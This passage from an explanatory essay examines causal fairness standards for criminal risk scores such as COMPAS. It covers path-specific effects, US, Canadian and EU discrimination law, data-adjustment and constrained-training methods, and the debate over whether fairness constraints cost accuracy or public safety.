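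Counterfactual fairness also does not address spurious gaps. A score based only on age would satisfy it, yet Rudin and colleagues found such a score as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard. This is one reason not to equate counterfactual fairness with statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that equivalence in its title.

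### Acceptable mediators and proxies

A third group of researchers judges each mediator or route separately. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a *resolving variable* as one that race influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. They define a *proxy* as one that race influences and that we think should not affect the prediction, such as a name. In their terms, a sceptic rejects every route from race to the score unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a benevolent analyst accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy.

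The sceptic and the benevolent analyst can reach opposite conclusions about policing, even if they agree that neighbourhood is a proxy and prior arrests are a resolving variable. One route runs from race to neighbourhood, then to patrols, arrests and the score. The sceptic accepts it because it passes through arrests, and the benevolent analyst rejects it because it passes through neighbourhood. If no variables have been labelled, the sceptic rejects all routes and the benevolent analyst accepts them all. The choice of default therefore determines whether the agency must justify a route or the defendant must challenge it. For detention decisions, the sceptic's default seems better, because an agency can explain its choice of inputs more easily than a defendant can challenge it.

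According to Kilbertus and colleagues, the sceptic's rule is a causal counterpart of statistical parity if no variable is resolving, and of error-rate balance, ProPublica's standard, if the outcome itself is the only resolving variable. But they prove that statistical measures are not enough in general to determine whether a score breaks the rule, because two different causal diagrams can produce the same data.

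Prior arrests reflect both a person's conduct and police patrols, so it is too crude to label them simply fair or unfair. Nabi and Shpitser therefore judge whole routes. In their example, an applicant's sex affects hiring at a construction company through two mediators, the number of children and a strength test. They consider the route through children unfair and the route through the strength test fair, though the same test would be unfair for accountants. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) instead limits indirect discrimination to effects through "redlining" attributes. All such rules have the same form, and *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) shows that forbidding every route reduces the rule to counterfactual fairness.

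Judging routes one at a time comes closest to how people argue about discrimination, since most people object to some causes of a gap and not to others. But the verdict depends on which routes are labelled fair. Nabi and Shpitser call human intuition the "gold standard", and intuitions about policing differ. In their analysis of COMPAS, they treated the use of prior convictions as fair "for illustration". The approach also needs data that researchers rarely have. Separating the nine points due to policing from the six due to conduct would require a record of all offences, including those that never led to an arrest.

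### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and business necessity

American discrimination law offers one way to choose among these positions. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. *Disparate impact* means disproportionately harming one group, even unintentionally, through a rule that doesn't mention race. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*.

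An employer can defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing *business necessity*, meaning that the job requires the rule. For example, requiring employees to lift 100 pounds may exclude more women than men, and it is unlawful unless the job requires it, according to Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026). Even if the employer shows business necessity, it can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

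Researchers often match these doctrines to the parts of a decomposition. Rajamanickam writes that the split "maps directly" onto the law, with direct effects as disparate treatment and indirect effects as disparate impact. Plečko and Bareinboim make the same connection, and Rho and colleagues say that causal measures represent both doctrines well. The match works for an employer who marks down black applicants' résumés, or for a lifting test that excludes women. It fails in other cases:

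| Situation | Part of the decomposition | Likely classification where both doctrines apply |
|---|---|---|
| An official adds postcode to a formula in order to raise black defendants' scores | Indirect | Disparate treatment |
| A formula uses employment answers that the researchers' data omit | Direct | Possibly disparate impact |
| A formula gives young people higher scores, and black defendants are younger | Spurious | Possibly disparate impact |
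| A formula uses convictions because they predict new offences | Indirect | Lawful if necessary |

The postcode case is the most serious failure. A second official might add postcode only because it improves the predictions, and end up with the same formula as the first. Every causal effect would then be identical, but only the first official would have discriminated intentionally. The officials differ in why they chose postcode, and the diagram of defendants' race, records and scores does not include their reasons. Evidence of those reasons would have to come from emails, meetings or the history of the decision.

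Plečko and Bareinboim make the reverse error in their analysis of COMPAS. They conclude from the direct effect of race that the predictions "clearly violate the disparate treatment doctrine". That effect is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that anyone treated defendants differently because of race, since missing questionnaire answers could account for it.

The two fields also use causation differently. In a disparate-impact case, a plaintiff has to show that the employer's practice caused the gap, whereas a decomposition estimates how much of it race caused. If an employer's age limit excludes more black than white applicants, the plaintiff does not need to show that race affects age.

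### The limited reach of these doctrines in sentencing

Business necessity comes from employment law, which does not cover criminal sentences. A defendant who challenges a risk score has to rely mainly on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a racially disproportionate impact alone does not violate that guarantee, and in *Arlington Heights* (1977) that a claimant must prove discriminatory intent.

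*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how hard it is to prove discriminatory purpose in a criminal case. Warren McCleskey, a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjustment for many other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but rejected the claim because McCleskey had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. A claim based on an estimated effect of race on COMPAS scores would face the same difficulty.

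Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include many police forces, courts and prisons. From 1966 until recently, a Justice Department regulation also prohibited these programmes from using methods that had a discriminatory effect. After *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private individuals could no longer sue under that regulation, but the department could still enforce it.

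### Federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". On 10 December, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its Title VI rules on discriminatory effects, and it will now pursue its funding recipients under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The Department of Transportation (2026) made a similar change in June, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

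In employment, the change is less complete because Congress put disparate impact into the statute. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded on 9 June that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been interpreting that statute unconstitutionally. Its opinion would make business necessity easier to prove and require plaintiffs to show more clearly that a practice caused the gap, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). State law can also go further in criminal cases, as in California, where the Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence without proving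 intent.

The Department of Justice argues that liability for unequal results pushes institutions to consider race and balance their outcomes by group. Counterfactual fairness gives this argument some support, since in the earlier example it required subtracting two arrests from every black defendant's record. But an agency can often reduce a gap without using race, for instance by no longer counting anyone's arrests for minor drug offences.

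Intentional use of a proxy remains unlawful under the new policy. In July 2025, the Attorney General advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of "facially neutral" criteria. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* describes a tension between this advice and the repeal of the rule five months later. The two are compatible if racial impact is used only as evidence of intent.

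On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, as Balingit (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*. The case concerns four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. A group of parents say that the district designed its race-neutral admissions policy to admit more black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. A court originally dismissed the case because Asian Americans were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. If the Supreme Court rules that showing disproportionate harm is unnecessary, a risk score could be unlawful because of why officials chose its inputs, even if an audit found no racial gap.

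### Canada and the European Union

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Canada's Supreme Court ruled partly in favor of Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, although no one had identified a route from race to the risk scores. Ewert objected that the prison service used five psychological and risk assessment tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous people. The court found that the service had breached its legal duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information, because it had long known of the concern and had not investigated. The court rejected his constitutional claims, including discrimination, because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners.

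Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Other AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending are classed as high-risk, and their providers must examine the training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The act does not list which causal routes from race to a score are forbidden, so a provider that finds a gap between racial groups must still work out whether it is unlawful.

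### Plečko and Bareinboim's test

Plečko and Bareinboim extend the idea of business necessity to risk scores. Someone first decides whether the direct, indirect and spurious effects are each permitted. An analyst then estimates each effect twice, once for the score and once for the real outcome, and checks two conditions:

$$\text{Forbidden: effect on score} = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Permitted: effect on score} = \text{effect on outcome}$$

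The second condition is the main addition to earlier path-specific standards, which did not limit how large a gap in scores the permitted routes could produce. If criminal records accounted for 5 points of the racial gap in rearrest, a score in which they accounted for 15 points would have passed the earlier standards. It fails the new test because it exaggerates the 5-point difference.

In their example, an imagined Broward County court forbids the direct and indirect effects and permits the spurious one. COMPAS fails on the first two and passes on the third. By their estimates, it would also fail if the court permitted all three, because its direct and indirect effects are larger than those in rearrest. This second result is less certain for the indirect effect, since dividing scores into high and low can enlarge an effect. The pass on the spurious effect is also inconclusive. A score passes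 on a permitted route when its effect does not differ significantly from the effect in rearrest, so almost any score could pass in a study with few defendants.

Plečko and Bareinboim claim that their test puts statistical parity and predictive parity at opposite ends of one scale. Suppose the racial gap in rearrest is 12 points, of which 9 are indirect, 3 are spurious and none are direct. If no effect is permitted, the gap in scores must be zero, which is statistical parity. If only the spurious effect is permitted, the gap must be 3 points. If all effects are permitted, the gap must be 12 points, as in a score that reproduces the real differences between the groups. Plečko and Bareinboim associate this end of the scale with predictive parity and argue that the choice between the two standards is a false dichotomy.

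If no effects are permitted, all three must be zero, so the gap in scores between the groups is also zero. But passing the test with all effects permitted does not guarantee predictive parity. For example, if 40 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants are rearrested, and the whole difference is a direct effect, a tool could give high scores to a random 40 percent of black defendants and a random 20 percent of white defendants. Its direct effect would be 20 points, the same as in the outcome, so it would pass. Yet among people with high scores, 40 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants would be rearrested, which violates predictive parity. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that a score satisfies predictive parity if it correctly estimates each person's risk from race, confounders and mediators, but their test does not check whether a score does this.

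The scale also leaves out error rates, the measure at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica compared error rates and did not ask for equal rates of high scores, so reconciling predictive parity with statistical parity does not settle its disagreement with Northpointe.

The test also does not determine who should choose the permitted routes. Plečko and Bareinboim expect the choice to come from "societal consensus and legal requirements". There is little consensus about policing, and American law on sentencing is mostly about intent. In practice, the agency that buys the score or the company that sells it may make the choice, and both have an interest in permitting more routes.

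Even if everyone agreed on which routes to permit, the result would still depend on whether the outcome is measured by arrests or offences. In the earlier example of unequal policing, black and white defendants offended equally often, but a score based on prior arrests exactly reproduced the 10-point gap in their rearrest rates. If a court permits the route through policing, the score passes because its gap matches the gap in rearrests. The same score would fail if researchers could measure offences instead, because the real gap would be zero.

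## What happens when effects judged unfair are removed from a score?

A court that forbids the direct and indirect effects of race needs a score without them. Deleting race from the formula would leave the indirect effect in place. Researchers usually either adjust the data before fitting a model or fit the model to the original data under a constraint.

### Adjusting the data

The software package fairadapt, which Drago Plečko developed with two colleagues, gives each person an estimate of the record they would have had as a member of another group. Suppose that white defendants are the reference group and that the court permits gaps due to age and sex. For the Broward County data, the adjustment then works roughly like this:

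1. Leave everyone's age and sex unchanged.
2. Find where a black defendant's juvenile record ranks among black defendants of the same age and sex. Replace it with the record at the same rank among white defendants of that age and sex.
3. Do the same for prior offences and then for the current charge, taking into account the values already adjusted.
4. Fit a model that predicts rearrest from age, sex and the adjusted records.

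For example, a 30-year-old black man may have three priors, while 70 percent of black men his age have fewer. If a man at the same rank among white men that age has one prior, the model treats the black man as having one. The agency has to know a new defendant's race to make this adjustment.

The method assumes that people would keep the same rank within their group if their race were different. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* shows that a score based on each person's rank within their own group satisfies statistical parity but may still change for a given person if their race changes, because someone who ranks high in one group might have ranked lower in the other. No experiment can settle how closely the two ranks match, because no one can be observed as a member of both groups.

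### Training under a constraint

Nabi and Shpitser proposed fitting a model in the usual way but accepting only models in which the forbidden effect is zero or close to it. Nabi and colleagues later developed a general version. Let $R(f)$ be the average error of a prediction rule $f$, and let $\Theta(f)$ be the forbidden effect of race on its predictions. They look for the rule that minimises

$$R(f) + \lambda\,\Theta(f)$$

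Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the ordinary model. The analyst then changes $\lambda$ until the forbidden effect reaches zero. For many constraints, a formula gives the solution directly from ordinary estimates, so the analyst can use standard software.

The invented example with the 28-point gap shows what such a model does. Treat its percentages as predicted risks of rearrest, and suppose that half of the defendants are black. The direct effect is 13 points. If $R$ is the mean squared error, the best rule with no direct effect makes these changes:

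| | Short record | Long record |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 20% → 25% | 60% → 65% |
| Black defendants | 30% → 20% | 80% → 77% |

The direct effect is now zero on average, but not for every defendant. Black defendants with long records still have a predicted risk 12 points higher than white defendants with the same record, while those with short records have a predicted risk 5 points lower. Leaving race out of the model would give everyone with a short record a predicted risk of 24 percent and everyone with a long record 73 percent. But it would increase the mean squared error about one and a half times as much as the constraint does, so fitting under the constraint does not produce that model.

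Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, build their business-necessity test into training by requiring permitted effects to match those in the real outcome. They also require each forbidden effect to be zero separately, which can give a very different result from adjusting the data. In the earlier example, adjusting the data subtracts the two extra arrests from every black defendant's record. Measured against the original records, the resulting score has an indirect effect of plus two arrests and a direct effect of minus two, which cancel out.

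In a linear example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a model that must remove both the direct effect of race and its indirect effect through the criminal record has to ignore race and the record entirely, so it gives everyone the same prediction. It loses even the information in the record that is unrelated to race. Plečko and Bareinboim calculate how much removing each effect increases prediction error and compare this with how much it narrows the racial gap. After applying the method to several real datasets, they concluded that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when fairness is defined causally.

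### The trade-off in the COMPAS data

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim used fairadapt to build the score their imagined Broward County court wanted, one with no direct or indirect effect of race. Neither effect differed significantly from zero in the new predictions. The direct, indirect and spurious effects added up to a racial gap of about 2.3 percentage points, nearly all of it spurious, compared with 17.5 points for COMPAS and 8.2 points for rearrest.

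They then varied which routes the court permitted: none, only the spurious one, only the indirect one, or both. They always removed the direct effect. For each choice, they ran the adjustment ten times and measured the racial gap in predictions, the racial difference in rearrest among people with the same prediction, and the AUC.

The gap in predictions was smallest when no routes were permitted, but those predictions were also the furthest from predictive parity. Permitting both routes produced the largest gap, along with the best predictive parity and accuracy. Permitting the spurious route made little difference, so most of the change came from the route through the criminal record.

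The direction of this trade-off is unsurprising, since non-white defendants in the data had more new arrests. A score that removes the gap must depart from the arrest figures, and every such departure counts as an error in the AUC, even if the gap comes from policing. The size is less certain, because the error bars show only how much the results varied when Plečko and Bareinboim repeated the adjustment on the same data.

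### Are causally fair policies worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) made a broader objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They proved that when a policy meets a common causal standard of fairness, there is almost always an available alternative that people would all prefer, even if they weigh the policy's goals differently.

Their main example is a college that wants both more graduates and more students from an underrepresented group. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability. A smaller, invented example shows why that is a poor policy. Suppose a college has 50 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty applicants in group A and 40 in group B are well prepared. A well-prepared student has a 90 percent chance of graduating, and any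 other student has a 30 percent chance. A lottery would admit about 25 students from each group, and about 30 of the 50 would graduate. If the college instead chose 24 well-prepared students from group A and 26 from group B, about 45 would graduate, and group B would get slightly more places than it could expect from the lottery.

The theorem covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two causal versions of error-rate balance. Its main conditions are:

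- Decision-makers agree on whether a favourable decision about a given person is worthwhile, and on how to rank people within each group. They may disagree about how much weight to give to group membership.
- The value of a favourable decision varies continuously, so ties are rare.
- Each group includes people for whom a favourable decision is worthwhile.
- For standards that concern the effects of race, a person's actual and counterfactual values are not tied together exactly.

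"Almost always" is used here in the technical sense that exceptions exist but make up a negligible part of all possible populations, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly one half.

The proof starts from the fact that the best policies set one threshold for each group. Suppose fairness requires the college to admit applicants who would graduate at the same rate in both groups. This links the two thresholds, and the number of places then fixes both. If fairness also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, neither threshold can be adjusted to meet that requirement, so those rates can match only by coincidence.

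Nilforoshan and colleagues also explain why counterfactual fairness can lead to a lottery. It requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the applicants they might have been if their race had been different. For the applicant with the highest chance, this is possible only if everyone in that average has the same chance. So if any applicant might have had any other test score under a different race, all applicants must have the same chance. A college that also knows applicants' ages may select on age, if race does not influence it, but still not on test scores. By the same reasoning, a recidivism score could use only age and sex.

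There is an exception if race changes everyone's value by a fixed amount, because an agency can then subtract that amount, as in the example with two extra arrests. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare. But fairadapt relies on a similar assumption when it matches each rank in one group to the same rank in the other. It can keep using criminal records only because it assumes each person would have had one particular record under another race. If that assumption is true, the theorem does not apply, but the data cannot confirm it.

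### Replies to the theorem

One reply to Nilforoshan and colleagues, who studied only decisions, is that fairness standards should apply to predictions instead. In answer to other critics, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* argues that a college can first make counterfactually fair predictions and then consider other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from some backgrounds. Applying the standard only to predictions makes it more workable, but it largely concedes the point about decisions, because the final decisions may no longer be counterfactually fair.

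A different reply is that the goal itself may be unfair. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, describe an employer who wants to serve as many customers as possible. People who take parental leave work fewer hours, so the employer can serve more customers by guessing from applications who will take leave. An employer who doesn't guess serves fewer customers, but that is no argument against this policy if the goal was unfair. They would change the goal, for example by adjusting working hours for parental leave, and then let the employer pursue it without further constraints. An agency using a risk score might similarly stop counting arrests for minor drug offences as failures.

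This is only partly a defence of causal fairness. Jørgensen and colleagues also object to constraining policies. In their example, counterfactual fairness would allow the employer to guess, because future leave does not affect what people write in an application. Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise suggest including a preference for diversity in the goal.

The theorem also doesn't cover the view that a causal path from race to a decision can be wrong in itself. Its measure of value depends on who gets a favourable decision, not on whether they would have got it if their race had been different. Someone who thinks it wrong to jail a man because of biased policing may accept worse results on the other goals to avoid doing so.

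The first condition is also harder to satisfy for bail than for college admissions. People who differ over how much risk justifies detention will disagree about whether to release a particular defendant, so the theorem applies only among people who agree on that threshold.

### Does fairness cost public safety?

In the best-known estimate for Broward County, Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculated in 2017 that equalizing false positive rates would raise violent crime by 7 percent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that such estimates overstate the harm, because tools like COMPAS predict rearrest rather than crime. If arrests exaggerate the risk posed by black defendants, a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests may make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

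Researchers tested this by training models to predict whether COMPAS rated a person high or low risk. A search program then produced models with smaller and smaller racial gaps. In the model closest to statistical parity, accuracy fell from 76 to 53 percent for black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. These figures appear to measure agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, since the training data do not record who was arrested again.

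For a second comparison they used Barenstein's corrected data on rearrest within two years. They also repeated the exercise with error-rate balance as the constraint. Their counts for 1,244 defendants give these totals:

| Model | Rated high risk | Rearrested after a low rating | Not rearrested after a high rating | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before statistical parity | 300 | 231 | 90 | 74% |
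| After statistical parity | 23 | 421 | 3 | 66% |
| Before error-rate balance | 431 | 151 | 141 | 77% |
| After error-rate balance | 219 | 261 | 39 | 76% |

(The article is inconsistent about whether "positive" means high or low risk. The counts match the known rearrest rates only if it means low risk.)

The model closest to statistical parity rates almost everyone low risk, including 607 of 621 black defendants and 614 of 623 others. It is therefore barely more informative than rating every defendant low risk, which would be correct 65 percent of the time. The error-rate balance model hardly changes overall accuracy, which supports the claim that fairness can be achieved with little loss of accuracy. But it also halves the number of high ratings, and its error rates still differ by race. Among people with a new arrest, it rated 51 percent of black defendants and 72 percent of the others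 low risk.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai count wrong ratings but do not estimate how much crime would follow. They argue that giving low ratings to more people who are later arrested is not necessarily harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure harm by violent crime, which they estimate only from arrests for violent crimes, where the evidence of biased arrests is weaker. They also keep the number of detainees fixed, so they can separate the harm caused by fairness requirements from the harm caused by detaining fewer people.

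Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right about cases like the earlier example of unequal policing, where 40 percent of people offend in every neighbourhood but police arrest 30 percent of people in heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and 10 percent elsewhere. If a court detains 100 people from the heavily patrolled neighbourhoods, it prevents about 40 offences and 30 arrests. If half of the 100 come from other neighbourhoods, it still prevents about 40 offences but only 20 arrests. An analyst who counted arrests would wrongly conclude that the second choice protects the public less.

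However, this argument concerns which people a court detains, not how many. If the court detained only 50 people, it would prevent 20 fewer offences, however biased the arrests were. Most of the additional low ratings in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's models come from giving fewer high ratings overall. Releasing more people may be a good policy, but it would still lead to more offences, even if the arrest data are biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that a constraint does not reduce public safety only if it corrects for no more than the actual bias in arrests, and they have no direct measure of that bias.

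They also cite research on *model multiplicity*, the finding that several models can usually predict an outcome equally well while treating groups differently. An agency can then choose the least discriminatory one without losing accuracy. This is a good reason to search for alternatives, but none of them may satisfy a strict constraint. Plečko and Bareinboim note that studies finding little or no trade-off often use equal error rates or calibration as their standard of fairness. Equalizing error rates may reduce accuracy only slightly when predictions are nearly perfect, but recidivism scores are not that accurate.

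### How judges respond

These estimates assume that a court follows the score, but a new score affects a defendant only if a judge acts on it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied how judges in Virginia used risk scores. As Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report, the judges changed their sentencing when they first received the scores but relied on them less over time. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in crime. They estimated that strict adherence to the scores would have sharply reduced the chance of incarceration, slightly increased recidivism, and led to relatively longer sentences for young defendants.

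Judges departed from the scores partly because they had aims besides preventing crime. At the same level of risk, they gave defendants under 23 sentences almost 30 percent shorter than those of older defendants. They also gave black defendants sentences 12 to 24 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same score. Lowering black defendants' scores would leave that difference in place unless judges also changed how they treated people with equal scores. Stevenson and Doleac warn that an algorithm designed to reduce bias in scores "will not necessarily reduce bias in use".
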